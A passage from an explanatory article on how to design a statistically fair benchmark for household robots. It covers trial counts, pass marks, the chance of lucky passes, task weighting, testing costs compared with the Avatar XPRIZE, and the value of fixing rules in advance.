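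The same calculation for a rate above 95 per cent gives 59 trials. In general, the number of trials needed is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of the rate, rounded up. The Wilson interval used for the Avatar results would give a slightly smaller lower limit for 14 successes, 78 per cent, because it also allows for error in the other direction.

A test of 14 trials with no failures allowed is quick to run, but it fails many good robots. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time should clearly pass, yet it has only a 23 per cent chance of completing all 14 trials without a failure. A longer test can allow some failures and be just as strict with robots that succeed 80 per cent of the time.

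| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 80% | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4% | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 5% | 34% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 4% | 41% | 81% |
| 100 | 13 | 5% | 88% | over 99% |

This is why the example uses 100 homes, with 87 successes as the pass mark. Having more entries also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten companies each entered a robot with a true success rate of 80 per cent, the chance of at least one passing would be 38 per cent. The organisers should therefore publish every entry and require any robot that passes to repeat the test with new homes and tasks.

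Wang said "about" 80 per cent, and a robot that succeeds exactly 80 per cent of the time would satisfy him but almost always fail this test. To give such a robot a fair chance, organisers could require evidence only that its success rate is above 70 per cent. The pass mark would then be 78 successes in 100, and the robot would pass about three times in four. Either choice is defensible if the organisers make it before they see the results.

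The claim that a robot can do 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of homes needs a different test. A robot could meet that standard by doing 80 per cent of tasks in four homes out of five and none in the fifth, which is only 64 per cent of tasks overall. Organisers would therefore have to try many tasks in each home. Fourteen successes in a row would show that the robot can do more than 80 per cent of tasks in one home. To show that this is true of more than 80 per cent of homes, the robot would have to repeat that result in 15 homes, making 210 trials without a failure. Fourteen homes are not quite enough, because a robot will occasionally pass in a home by luck. Even a robot that succeeded 99 per cent of the time would complete all 210 trials without a failure only about once in eight attempts, so a practical test would have to be longer and allow some failures.

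The weighting of tasks also affects the result. If the group drew chores according to how often people do them, a robot that could only carry dishes and pick things up might do very well. Giving each category the same number of trials prevents this, but a robot that succeeded at everything in nine categories and failed every cooking trial would still score 90 per cent and would probably pass. A buyer who wanted a robot to cook would need the results for each category, although ten trials per category give only a rough estimate.

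### The price of a hidden, repeated test

If each home takes three people half a day, testing one robot in 100 homes takes 150 person-days, not counting the human baseline. At $1,000 per person-day, that is $150,000 per robot, or $3 million for 20 robots. This is a lot for a university but not for a major prize. The Avatar XPRIZE had a purse of $10 million, and Hauser and colleagues report that its teams raised more than $50 million.

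Organisers can save money by ending a robot's trial at its 14th failure, since it can no longer pass. A robot that succeeds half the time would reach that point after about 28 homes on average. Simulation could screen out weak entrants even more cheaply. Corke and colleagues also argue that only simulation allows exact repeats, because camera noise and small differences in starting position make every physical run different. But a simulated kitchen contains only what its programmers thought to include, so it can't replace a visit to a stranger's home.

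Keeping tasks secret means continually writing new ones, because later teams can practise any task they have seen a robot attempt on video. The new tasks need to be about as difficult as the old ones. If they are easier, next year's robots will seem to have improved more than they have.

A test like this would also be dull to watch. About 2,500 people attended the Avatar final and almost 10,000 watched online, but they were watching a mission on an imaginary planet. Few people would watch a robot work through 63 laundry baskets. Pippine and colleagues recommend balancing the scientific demonstration against the needs of spectators, and a contest that depends on sponsors can't ignore its audience.

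Fixing everything in advance also has risks. A list of chores from 2026 might leave out help for a frail resident, which could turn out to be the main reason people buy such robots. The group might also discover after ten homes that its time limit is unreasonable. It can reduce these risks by first running a pilot in a few homes whose results don't count. If it still finds a serious fault during the test, it should finish under the old rules, publish the result with the fault explained, and correct the rules for the next edition.

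Organisers could combine a public show with a careful test by awarding the medal and prize money at a public final, then sending the best few robots to 100 homes over the following months. They would not announce that a robot had reached Wang's milestone until the home trials were complete.
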